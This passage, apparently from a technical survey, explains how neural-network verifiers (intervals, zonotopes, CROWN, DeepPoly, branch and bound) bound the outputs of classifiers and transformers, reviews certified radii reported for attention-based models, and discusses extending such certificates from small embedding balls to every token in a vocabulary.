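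A loose error term can remove the zonotope's entire advantage over intervals. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) work through a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. They use a shift and an error term twice as large as DeepZ's and get an upper limit of 3, the same as intervals give. DeepZ's rule gives 2.5, and the true maximum is 2. Their main contribution is a zonotope that also tracks the difference between two runs of a network. With it, they prove claims about pairs of similar inputs anywhere in the input space for networks with 500 ReLUs, whereas earlier tools could handle about 15.

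DeepZ itself scales further, because it handles only one small region at a time. On a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units, it proved 97% of the test cases for pixel changes of up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. On a second classifier, with 34,688 hidden units, the share of cases it proved fell as the input set grew, from 97% for changes of up to 0.1 to 79% for 0.2 and 37% for 0.3. Some of the unproved cases may be real misclassifications, but larger input sets also make more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds an error term, which makes the analysis slower and less precise. Both classifiers had been trained with methods designed to make them provably robust.

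### Linear bounds

The third approach encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines that need not be parallel. For an unstable ReLU with input h between l and u, these are

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a version called CROWN, which also covers smooth functions such as tanh. Where the curve bends in only one direction, the line through its endpoints bounds it on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other.

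CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards, because turning these lines into a range for every neuron and carrying on forwards would lose the dependencies again. To get an upper bound on the margin, it replaces each activation by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the affine formula of the layer below, collects terms, and repeats until only the inputs remain.

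In the example, a₁ has coefficient 2, so its upper line, 0.5h₁ + 1, takes its place. The second ReLU is stable, so a₂ = h₂. Then

m ≤ 2(0.5h₁ + 1) + 0.1h₂ − 4.2 = h₁ + 0.1h₂ − 2.2

and substituting the first layer gives

m ≤ x₁ − 2.7x₂ − 1.1

On the input box, the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals −0.1, so linear bounds also prove the claim. The proof would fail if we computed limits for A and B separately and then subtracted them, because that gives an upper limit of 1.7.

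The last step has a closed formula. Suppose the substitution ends with m ≤ Λx + c, where Λ is a row of coefficients, and the inputs are all points within distance ε of a centre x₀. Then

m ≤ Λx₀ + c + ε‖Λ‖_q

The norm ‖·‖_q depends on how one measures distance. If ε limits the change in each number separately, ‖Λ‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If ε limits the Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of Λ. The example has centre (0.5, 0.5), ε = 0.5 and coefficients 1 and −2.7, so the formula gives −0.85 − 1.1 + 0.5 × 3.7 = −0.1.

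People often want to know the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. We cannot solve the formula for ε directly, because the lines also depend on ε through l and u. Zhang and colleagues therefore use binary search, raising ε if the proof succeeds and lowering it if it fails.

CROWN needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines. It finds them with the same backward procedure, treating each neuron in turn as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. CROWN could process a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines to be parallel, as in DeepZ. Letting the slopes differ increased the certified radius by up to 26%.

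*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar method called DeepPoly. It keeps only one lower line for each ReLU, although ReLU(h) ≥ 0 and ReLU(h) ≥ h are both true, because backward substitution would produce 2ᵖ formulas if each of p activations in a formula had two lower lines. DeepPoly picks the line that leaves the smaller area. This line has slope 0 if the range of h extends at least as far below zero as above it, and slope 1 otherwise. CROWN uses the same criterion.

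### Optimised slopes

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but choosing one that keeps the area around a single ReLU small does not guarantee a tight bound on the margin. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore optimizes the slopes directly. It computes the bound on the margin, takes its gradient with respect to all the slopes, adjusts them to tighten the bound, and repeats. The bound is valid at every step, so the optimization can stop at any point.

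In the example, the slope affects only the lower limit of the margin, because the upper limit uses the upper line. A slope of 0 gives a lower limit of −4.1, a slope of 1 gives −7.8, and a slope of 0.05 gives −4, which is the true minimum. The table shows the limits from each method.

| Method | Lower limit of m | Upper limit of m | Proves that A never wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | −4.0 | −0.1 | |
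| Intervals, A and B separately | −7.1 | 3.2 | no |
| Intervals, last layer merged | −4.1 | 0.2 | no |
| Zonotope with DeepZ's rule | −5.8 | −0.1 | yes |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | −4.1 | −0.1 | yes |
| Linear bounds, slope 0.05 | −4.0 | −0.1 | yes |

The zonotope has a worse lower limit than the merged intervals, so neither domain is always better. A verifier can run both and keep the tighter limit on each side.

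Slopes matter more in deep networks, where the lower lines also affect the upper limit. The usual alternative is linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can use both lower lines of every ReLU at once. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same limit as the linear programme. But Xu and colleagues also let the slopes tighten l and u in the earlier layers, which a linear programme cannot do because the problem would no longer be linear. In their tests, the resulting limits could be tighter than those from linear programming, and computing them on a GPU was one or two orders of magnitude faster.

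### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into pieces and bound each one separately. Each piece has narrower ranges, so its bound is tighter. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes the general procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled pieces. It takes one, splits it, computes a bound for each part, and discards every part whose bound proves the claim. It also tests actual inputs, since a single violation disproves the claim. The claim is proved once the list is empty.

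Intervals can prove the example if the range of x₂ is split. Splitting it in the middle gives an upper limit of −2.8 for the half with larger x₂ and 0.05 for the half with smaller x₂. Splitting the half with smaller x₂ again gives limits of −0.025 and −1.45. All three pieces now have limits below zero, so A never wins. This took five interval computations, including the first failed one, whereas the zonotope needed a single pass.

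Anderson and colleagues' verifier, Charon, combines the proof attempts with a search for violations. It first uses gradients to look for an input that violates the claim. If it finds none, it attempts a proof, and if the proof fails, it splits the region and repeats the process on both parts. A policy learned from earlier problems chooses the domain and where to split. On their benchmarks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, an earlier interval-based verifier.

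Splitting the input ranges takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, so four free tokens give 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) splits on ReLUs instead, which made it possible to verify image networks with many inputs, where previous methods often failed. The paper also shows that several earlier verifiers are special cases of branch and bound.

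Splitting on a ReLU creates one piece where its input is negative and one where it is not. The ReLU is linear on each piece, so its enclosure is exact there. In the example, the piece with h₁ < 0 has a₁ = 0 and a margin of at most −3.8. In the other piece, a₁ = h₁ and the margin is at most −0.1.

Xu and colleagues prove that backward substitution alone does not guarantee exact answers, even after every ReLU has been split. The procedure makes the ReLU linear but then ignores the condition that defines the piece. For the piece with h₁ ≥ 0, it gives a lower bound of −7.8, reached at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. That point is outside the piece because h₁ is −2 there, and the true minimum on the piece is −4. With many splits, some pieces contain no inputs, and the verifier may not detect them. Linear programming keeps the conditions and can detect empty pieces. Xu and colleagues prove that using it to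 check for empty pieces, once no ReLUs are left to split, is enough to make the method complete.

They solve the linear programme only when the fast method stops making progress. On one set of image-classification problems, a verifier that used linear programming throughout needed an average of 1,471 pieces and 1,335 seconds. Theirs needed an average of 9,233 pieces but only 42 seconds, because it bounds hundreds of pieces at a time on a GPU. Researchers compare such tools every year on shared problems and identical hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the most recent comparison.

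This is harder for language models for two reasons. First, n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ pieces, and the smallest GPT-2 applies its nonlinear function 36,864 times per token. Second, that function is the GELU, which is curved. Splitting its input range tightens the enclosing lines, but no finite number of splits makes the function linear, so the completeness proof for ReLU networks does not apply.

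## Bounding attention, and what has been certified

So far, a verifier has needed rules only for affine steps and for functions of a single number, such as the ReLU or the GELU. Attention requires more because each score is a sum of products, and the prompt can affect both factors, the query entry and the key entry. Softmax then divides by a sum over every position in view, and the resulting weights multiply values that are also uncertain. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented the first verifier for transformers and called this problem cross-nonlinearity.

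Shi and colleagues also had to handle the dependence between positions. In the classifiers they studied, every position attends to every other, so changing one word changes the vectors at all positions after the first attention layer. Backward substitution must record how each position depends on all n positions of each earlier layer, which multiplies the number of coefficient matrices by n. They avoid this by working forwards inside attention and backwards everywhere else. In the forward steps, they write the bounds directly in terms of the few words that may change. Later papers call the method CROWN-BaF, for "backward and forward".

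To compare the options, they measured the certified radius, the largest perturbation of a word's embedding for which the verifier proves that the prediction stays the same. On small classifiers of Yelp reviews, working backwards throughout gave an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds. The combination gave 0.946 in 26 seconds. Working forwards throughout took 12 seconds, but the radius fell to 0.599.

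### Planes that bound a product

Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y lies between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

The right-hand side is linear, so its graph is a plane that lies below the curved surface xy everywhere on the box. Starting from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives a plane above it:

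xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

Shi and colleagues use these two planes. Each has a mirror image, which comes from measuring x from the other end of its range:

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y
xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

As with the ReLU, linear bounds can give tighter limits than intervals when a later step reuses a number. Let x and y both range from 0.9 to 1.1, and suppose the network computes xy − x. Intervals give a lower limit of 0.81 − 1.1 = −0.29. The first plane gives xy − x ≥ −0.1x + 0.9y − 0.81, whose right side is never below −0.11, the true minimum of xy − x.

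The gap between xy and the first plane is exactly (x − l_x)(y − l_y). Let r_x and r_y be the half-widths of the two ranges. Averaged over the box, x − l_x is r_x and y − l_y is r_y, so the average gap is r_x r_y. The gap at the far corner is four times the average. If both ranges become ten times as wide, the gap grows a hundredfold, whereas the gap of a ReLU would grow only tenfold.

No other plane has a smaller average gap. Let a and b be x and y measured from the middle of their ranges. Then xy equals ab apart from linear terms, which a plane can match exactly. At the two corners where a and b have opposite signs, ab is −r_x r_y, so a lower plane is at most −r_x r_y at both. The centre of the box is halfway between these corners, so the plane is at most −r_x r_y there too. The average of a plane over a box is its value at the centre, and the average of ab is zero, so the average gap is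 at least r_x r_y.

If one factor is fixed, its half-width is zero and the planes are exact. For example, in a GPT model, the keys of fixed text before the free tokens are the same for every prompt, so multiplying them by an uncertain query adds no error.

### Choosing between the planes

The plane with the smallest average gap is not always the best one for a proof, because the proof depends on the gap at the inputs where the margin is worst, after all the later layers have had their effect. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes each plane with its mirror image. Any weighted average of a lower plane and its mirror image is also a lower plane, with the same average gap. Gradient descent then adjusts the mixing weights throughout the network to tighten the bound on the final margin, much as Xu and colleagues adjust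 the slopes of ReLU bounds.

The even mixture halves the largest gap, to 2r_x r_y, and makes the upper and lower planes parallel, as a zonotope requires. If both ranges are centred on zero, the planes are horizontal and bound xy only between −r_x r_y and r_x r_y, the same bounds that intervals give.

Huang and colleagues also tried curved bounds. For x and y between −1 and 1, one of them is

xy ≥ (x + y)²/2 − 1

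The curved bound has an average gap of two thirds, compared with 1 for a plane. Because it curves upwards, every plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound, and the verifier can choose where the plane touches. In the reported tests, mixing the original planes usually worked better.

Using a plane and its mirror image together would be better still, because the higher of two lower planes has an average gap of only r_x r_y/3. But backward substitution cannot carry two lower bounds for every product, for the same reason that DeepPoly keeps only one lower line for each ReLU. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the higher of two planes L₁ and L₂ as

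max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

This turns the choice into the familiar problem of bounding a ReLU, which can be done in many ways. Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α between 0 and 1 gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, so their verifier, BuFFeT, searches the same mixtures as Huang and colleagues do.

BuFFeT has a fast version, which picks one plane by DeepPoly's area rule, and a slow one, which optimises α. The fast version's measured gains are hard to explain from the published formula. If only the ranges of x and y are given, L₂ − L₁ runs from −4r_x r_y to 4r_x r_y, so the two areas are always equal and the rule gives no basis for choosing between the planes. The gains presumably come from the code, which may use joint bounds on x and y or break ties in a way that helps.

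### Softmax in pieces

Shi and colleagues split softmax into three steps: take the exponential of each score, take the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials, and multiply the two. As in CROWN, the upper bound on the exponential is the chord between the ends of its range, and the lower bound is a tangent. The tangent must stay positive, because otherwise the lower bound on the sum might reach zero and the reciprocal would have no upper bound. The tangent must therefore touch the curve within 1 of the lower end of the range.

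For narrow ranges this restriction has little effect, but for wide ones the bounds become useless. If a score can lie anywhere from −8 to 8, the tangent must touch the curve at a score just below −7. At a score of 8 the exponential is 2,981, but the tangent gives a lower bound of only 0.014. At a score of 0 the exponential is 1, and the chord gives an upper bound of about 1,490.

Splitting softmax also loses the information that the numerator is one of the terms in the denominator. Suppose two positions have scores between −1 and 1. The exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the first interval by the second gives a weight of up to 3.69, although no attention weight can exceed 1. Writing the first weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88, because each score then appears only once.

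An attention weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, so its exact minimum and maximum lie at two corners of the box of scores. Linear bounds are harder to find. *GaLileo*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, bounds softmax in one step instead of splitting it. Its lower plane passes through the corner where the weight is smallest. For each score, with the others held at that corner, the plane's slope is the smaller of the slope of softmax there and the slope of the chord across that score's range.

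As printed, this formula is unsound. Suppose the first of two scores lies between 0 and 4 and the second between −4 and 0. The weight on the first position is smallest at the corner where both scores are 0, and there it equals 0.5. From that corner, raising only the first score to 4 increases the weight by 0.48, and so does lowering only the second to −4. The plane adds both increases to 0.5 and gives a lower bound of 1.46 for a weight that is just below 1. The published proof assumes that a score has its smallest effect when the other scores are at the corner, which stops being true as the weight approaches 1. Unless the code uses a different formula, some of GaLileo's radii may be too large.

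Wei and colleagues (2023) derived convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds for softmax, so tangents to them are also valid bounds. Liu and colleagues tested one version on a three-layer classifier at a fixed perturbation size, and it improved the lower bound on the margin by 1.2% on average. Optimising the planes that bound products improved it by 0.5%, and the two together improved it by 1.6%. The two changes tighten different steps, so it makes sense to combine them, but neither made a large difference in this test.

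The last step of attention multiplies the weights by the values and adds the products. Bounding each product separately ignores that the weights sum to one. If two values lie between 4 and 6 and each weight lies between 0.1 and 0.9, adding the separate bounds gives a range of 0.8 to 10.8, although every weighted average lies between 4 and 6. A verifier can always use the range of the values themselves, which is a valid bound even when nothing is known about the individual weights.

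### A head with 64 dimensions

The effect of wide ranges is easiest to see in a single attention head. Suppose each query and key has 64 entries, a common size, and each entry can lie anywhere between −r and r. The product of a query entry and a key entry then lies between −r² and r², so the sum of 64 such products lies between −64r² and 64r². Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a scaled score between −8r² and 8r². The table shows how loosely this range constrains the attention weights as r grows.

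| r | Scaled score | Largest difference between two scores | Weight with 2 positions | Weight with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.08 | 0.16 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| 0.25 | ±0.5 | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.004 to 0.027 |
| 0.5 | ±2 | 4 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.0002 to 0.36 |
| 1 | ±8 | 16 | 10⁻⁷ to almost 1 | 10⁻⁹ to almost 1 |

At r = 1, one position can have almost nine million times the weight of another, so the verifier can determine almost nothing about where the head attends.

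These ranges are exact for the box. If every query entry is 1, a key of all 1s has a scaled score of 8 and a key of all −1s has a scaled score of −8. But if we drew all the entries at random between −1 and 1, the scaled score would have a standard deviation of one third, so a score of 8 would be 24 standard deviations from the mean. A real network may be unable to produce such extreme vectors, but a box cannot exclude them.

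If the queries and keys instead stay within r of known, non-zero vectors, the score is the sum of a part that is linear in the changes, which planes and zonotopes handle exactly, and a remainder of at most 8r². The remainder is at most 0.08 at r = 0.1, too small to matter much, but at r = 1 the bound is again 8. This is why the verifiers below can prove things about small movements of an embedding but little about large ones.

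### Normalisation

Subtracting the mean, the first step of normalisation, is affine, so it adds no error. Dividing by the standard deviation requires squares, a square root, a reciprocal and another product, each of which must be bounded separately.

Squaring causes most of the trouble. If a number can be positive or negative, the lower line for its square is zero. With a larger perturbation, many of the numbers in a vector can change sign, so the computed lower limit of the standard deviation approaches zero, and dividing by it gives very large upper limits.

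Shi and colleagues trained their classifiers without the division. For one-layer classifiers of Yelp reviews, accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%, while the average certified radius rose from 0.019 to 0.483. The two radii are on different scales, because embeddings lay further apart in the standard model. A fairer comparison divides each radius by the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, and this ratio rose from 0.13% to 48%.

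Later work has mostly kept this simplification. It is easy to adopt when training a classifier in order to verify it, but one cannot delete the division from a finished language model that depends on it. GPT-2 and models that use RMSnorm do depend on it, so certificates for simplified transformers do not carry over to them, even in principle.

### Certified radii up to 2026

All the main experiments have a similar design. The model labels a sentence positive or negative. The verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same when the embedding of one word moves by at most ε and the other words stay fixed. Binary search then finds the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. The sentences come from Yelp reviews or from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of phrases from film reviews.

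Shi and colleagues trained classifiers with up to three layers, four heads and 256 numbers per position. They left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly. On Yelp, the average certified radius in Euclidean distance was 0.483 with one layer, 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three. Interval bounds gave 0.0003 with one layer and less than a billionth with three.

They also computed an upper bound on the radius. Since only one word changed, they could try every word in the vocabulary and find the nearest one that flipped the label. On Yelp that word was about 1.0 to 1.1 away on average, and the certified radius reached 48% of that distance with one layer, 14% with two and 7% with three. On SST it reached 69%, 50% and 29%. Some of the gap between the two distances may be real sensitivity, because a vector between two words can change the label even if no nearby word does.

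As a further check, they ranked words by radius, since words that matter to the label should have small radii. In ten Yelp reviews, the words with the smallest radii included "terrible", "great" and "perfect", and those with the largest were mostly full stops and words such as "the". So the bounds are tight enough to reflect something about the model.

### DeepT and GaLileo

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes. The error terms in an ordinary zonotope vary independently, which is wasteful when the allowed inputs form a ball, because the zonotope has to enclose the ball in a box. In 256 dimensions, the corners of that box are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

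DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds a group of error terms with a joint limit, for example that their squares sum to at most 1. Under that limit, the group's contribution to a value's range depends on the Euclidean length of its coefficients instead of the sum of their absolute values. DeepT can therefore represent the starting ball of inputs exactly. The error terms that later layers add still vary separately.

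Bonaert and colleagues report average radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They also certified sentences against synonym substitution.

Later papers describe DeepT's precision differently. Huang and colleagues write that it does not outperform Shi and colleagues' backward method but is notably more efficient. Zhang and colleagues write that it is more precise than CROWN-BaF but slower. Both can be right, because working backwards throughout gives tighter bounds than the CROWN-BaF combination but is slower, and DeepT may fall between the two.

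GaLileo's tests on Yelp fit this reading. With three layers, DeepT's average radius was 0.194 and CROWN-BaF's was 0.137. With six layers, DeepT's was 0.088, about 16 times as large as CROWN-BaF's 0.0056, but it took 48 seconds instead of 27. A large multiple can therefore mean mainly that the earlier method's radius was close to zero.

GaLileo was tested on transformers with up to 12 layers. Zhang and colleagues report radii up to 3.24 times as large as CROWN-BaF's in about the same time, although the largest ratio in their detailed comparison is 2.91. On SST, with 128 numbers per position, the gain was 3% with three layers, 34% with six and 27% with twelve. These figures depend on the softmax formula discussed above.

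The table lists average radii, in Euclidean distance, when one word is perturbed. The models and test sentences differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Source and method | Data | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, CROWN-BaF | Yelp | 0.483 | 0.149 | 0.072 | | |
| Shi and colleagues, CROWN-BaF | SST | 0.454 | 0.315 | 0.173 | | |
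| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-BaF | Yelp | | | 0.137 | 0.0056 | |
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepT | Yelp | | | 0.194 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-BaF | SST | | | 0.328 | 0.083 | 0.0037 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GaLileo | SST | | | 0.337 | 0.111 | 0.0047 |
| Huang and colleagues, earlier planes | Yelp | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.130 | | |
| Huang and colleagues, mixed planes | Yelp | 0.323 | 0.221 | 0.142 | | |
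| Huang and colleagues, earlier planes | SST | 0.466 | 0.329 | 0.271 | | |
| Huang and colleagues, mixed planes | SST | 0.468 | 0.336 | 0.279 | | |

### What optimised planes add

The mixed planes that Huang and colleagues optimise gave small but consistent gains in average radius, of 5% to 9% on Yelp and 3% or less on SST. With two or three layers, mixing gave the largest radius of the three methods they compared for most combinations of sentence and word.

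With three layers, the new method took up to 100 seconds to check one radius, compared with up to 21 seconds for the earlier planes. Finding the largest radius takes about 15 such checks, so it can take 25 minutes for a single word in a single sentence.

Liu and colleagues found larger gains in deeper models. They tested BuFFeT on classifiers with one, two, three and six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. Using two datasets gave them ten models, and they ran 140 tasks on each. They measured perturbations by the sum of the absolute changes, so their radii don't belong in the table.

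With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as CROWN-BaF. With six layers, optimising the planes increased the radius by a factor of up to 3.6, and the fast rule increased it by a factor of up to 1.8. On TinyBERT, the largest increase was by a factor of about 2.7. These figures are best cases, but the optimised version did worse than CROWN-BaF on only one of the 1,400 tasks.

Optimisation made the search for a radius take 34 to 97 times as long. The average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes for six-layer SST models, and from 4 seconds to almost 5 minutes for TinyBERT on the same data. The fast rule took at most 1.7 times as long as CROWN-BaF, so it is reasonable to try it before the optimised one.

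### What the certificates are about

Each of these radii certifies that a classifier's label stays the same while the embeddings of one or two words, or occasionally a few more, move slightly. The classifier has only two labels, so there is only one margin to bound. The same methods can bound the margin between two tokens of a language model.

Perturbing more words at once shrinks the certified radius quickly. In Shi and colleagues' three-layer Yelp models, it fell from 0.072 for one word to 0.035 for two, though the two-word test used shorter sentences. Zhang and colleagues perturbed up to five words, choosing those with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST model, the radius was 0.149 for two words, 0.073 for three and 0.047 for five. They also tested small image transformers, where every part of the input could change. The average radius was 0.0037 with two layers and 0.00003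 with four.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around an embedding may contain few meaningful words, which limits what their certificates establish about language. When only one word changes, checking every substitute, as Shi and colleagues do, is enough to find which ones flip the label, so no bounds are needed. A certificate adds to this check only when there are too many combinations to try, and with free tokens those combinations include words whose embeddings are far apart.

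## From nearby embeddings to any token

A certified radius limits how far an embedding may move, but a prompter can only swap one token for another, which changes the embedding from one of V fixed points to another.

A small ball around a token's embedding may contain no other token. The certificate then covers just one real prompt, and running that prompt would have given the same information. If the region is large enough to contain the whole vocabulary, nearly all of it consists of vectors that belong to no token. For example, any convex region that contains the embeddings of "yes" and "no" also contains the point halfway between them, so the verifier has to prove the claim there too, although no prompt can put that vector into the model.

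Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. In their experiments on classifiers, smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer of the reworded sentences that the certificates were supposed to cover.

### Three ways to cover a free position

To certify a claim about all tokens, a verifier must start from a cover, meaning one or more regions that together contain every embedding allowed at a free position. The simplest cover is a box that spans, in each coordinate, the lowest to the highest value among the token embeddings.

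The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the embeddings. It consists of their weighted averages,

Σₜ λₜeₜ, with every λₜ ≥ 0 and Σₜ λₜ = 1

where eₜ is the embedding of token t. One can also divide the vocabulary into cells of similar tokens, cover each cell with its own box or hull, and prove the claim for each cell separately.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let each token's key equal its embedding, and let the query be (1, 1). A token's attention score is then the sum of its two coordinates, so the highest score any token gets is 1. The smallest box containing the embeddings runs from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, so it includes the point (1, 1), which scores 2. The convex hull is the square with the four embeddings as its corners, and the highest score in it is 1, the same as the true maximum.

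The difference grows with the number of dimensions. If the tokens lie at 1 and −1 along each of d axes and the query is all ones, the hull still gives 1, but the box gives d. Real embeddings are less regular, so random vectors may be a better guide. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens had embeddings of 768 independent, normally distributed numbers and the query pointed in a random direction, the box would overstate the highest score by a factor of about 22.

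A verifier can tighten either cover by applying it later in the computation. Before the first attention layer, each position's vector depends on one token only, so the verifier can compute the normalised vector, query, key and value exactly for all V tokens and cover those instead of the raw embeddings. The division in the first normalisation step, which causes much trouble elsewhere, then adds no error. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took the same approach in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, passing each word through a trained layer before drawing the box around the results.

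### Why the hull is exact for one score

For a fixed query, the attention score is a linear function of the key. The score of a weighted average of keys is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The maximum over the hull is therefore reached at a token.

If both positions are free, the score is xᵀMy, where x and y are the vectors at the two positions and M combines the query and key matrices. This function is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Suppose a pair of points in the two hulls gives the highest score. With y fixed, we can replace x with a token without lowering the score. With that token fixed, we can replace y in the same way. Two real tokens therefore reach the maximum, so the hull's bound is again exact. In the four-token example, if queries also equal embeddings, the score for two free tokens lies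 between −1 and 1. The hull gives this range, while the box gives −2 to 2.

Finding the maximum requires checking all pairs of tokens. For GPT-2 that is 2.5 × 10⁹ inner products of 64-dimensional vectors, which a data-centre GPU can compute in well under a second.

The argument fails for a position's score with itself, because x then appears twice and the function is no longer bilinear. In the example, every token's score with itself is 1, but the hull contains the point (0, 0), whose score with itself is 0. This is easy to fix by computing all the tokens' scores with themselves, since there are only V of them.

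Linear bounds can also use the hull for a whole network. Suppose backward substitution has reduced the margin to a constant c plus a row of coefficients Λₚ for each free position p. Then

m ≤ c + maxₜ Λ₁·eₜ + … + maxₜ Λₖ·eₜ

With three free tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, this formula requires about 150,000 inner products, which take almost no time to compute. It needs only the corners of the hull, which are tokens, and not the flat faces, which would be infeasible to compute in hundreds of dimensions. However, its coefficients come from planes and lines that are loose because they must cover wide ranges, and computing the last step exactly does not tighten them.

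### Where the hull loses precision

Because softmax is nonlinear, a blend of two token embeddings can produce a value outside the range of the values the two tokens produce. Suppose a free position holds one of two tokens, with scores of −4 and 4, and competes for attention with one fixed token whose score is 0. Suppose also that the margin depends on the free position's attention weight minus one eighth of its score, where the residual connection supplies the score term. This quantity is 0.52 for the first token and 0.48 for the second, but 0.63 for a vector between them with a score of about 1.8. If the proof requires the quantity to stay below 0.6, the claim is true for both tokens but false for that vector, so no method can prove it on the hull.

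Feed-forward layers cause the same problem. Suppose that a network computes

m = 0.5 − |x₁| − |x₂|

which it can do with four ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For each of the four tokens in the earlier example, m is −0.5. At (0, 0) it is 0.5. A perfect optimiser would still report a false alarm, because the error lies in the region and not in the bounds.

Dividing the four tokens into two cells can repair this. If one cell contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), its hull is the line between them, where |x₁| + |x₂| is always 1 and m is always −0.5. The same holds for the cell containing the other two tokens. But a cell made of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) still has (0, 0) in its hull, so the proof fails. It also fails if we use boxes instead of hulls for the first division, because the box around (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a corner at (0, 0).

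After the first attention layer, the vector at each position may depend on all k free tokens, so it can take up to Vᵏ values, which is too many to list. The verifier must instead enclose them in a zonotope, a box or linear bounds, and later layers add to any slack this creates.

### Splitting the vocabulary

Branch and bound works on tokens much as it does on ReLUs. The verifier starts with one cell at each free position, containing the whole vocabulary. At each split, it divides the cell at one position in two and bounds each combination of cells separately.

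This procedure is complete, unlike splitting on a GELU, because once every cell contains one token, the combination is a single prompt that the verifier can run. Splitting also lets the verifier choose a different rival token for each combination.

The amount of computation depends on how large the cells can be while the bounds still succeed. With cells of c tokens, there are about (V/c)ᵏ combinations. The table gives this count for GPT-2's vocabulary, and the time needed to run every prompt in one combination of three cells at the million runs per second assumed for the smallest GPT-2.

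| Tokens per cell | Combinations, 3 free tokens | Combinations, 4 free tokens | Time to run one combination of 3 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁶ | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1 second |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 millisecond |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 microsecond |

These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment. They assume that the bounds are tight enough to prove the claim on every combination of cells of the given size, and getting bounds that tight is the hard part.

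If cells of 1,000 tokens worked, three free tokens would need about 130,000 bound computations. In tests by Huang, Wei and colleagues, the planes that Shi and colleagues introduced took up to 21 seconds per check on a three-layer classifier. At 21 seconds each, the computations would take one machine about a month, but many machines could share the work. Each bound would probably take longer on GPT-2, which is much larger than that classifier.

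Cells of ten tokens look far less attractive. They need about 10¹¹ bound computations, each of which replaces only 1,000 runs of the model, so a bound that takes longer than a millisecond is slower than trying the prompts. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs and would be fast enough, but they are the loosest.

How tokens are grouped matters as much as the cell size. With the random embeddings described above, a coordinate's highest value is about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean across the whole vocabulary, about 3.2 among 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, and 1.5 among ten. The gap between a product and its planes is proportional to the widths of both ranges, so random cells of 1,000 tokens would leave about 60% of the whole-vocabulary gap. Grouping similar tokens should reduce the gap further, but how much depends on whether the model's embeddings form tight clusters.

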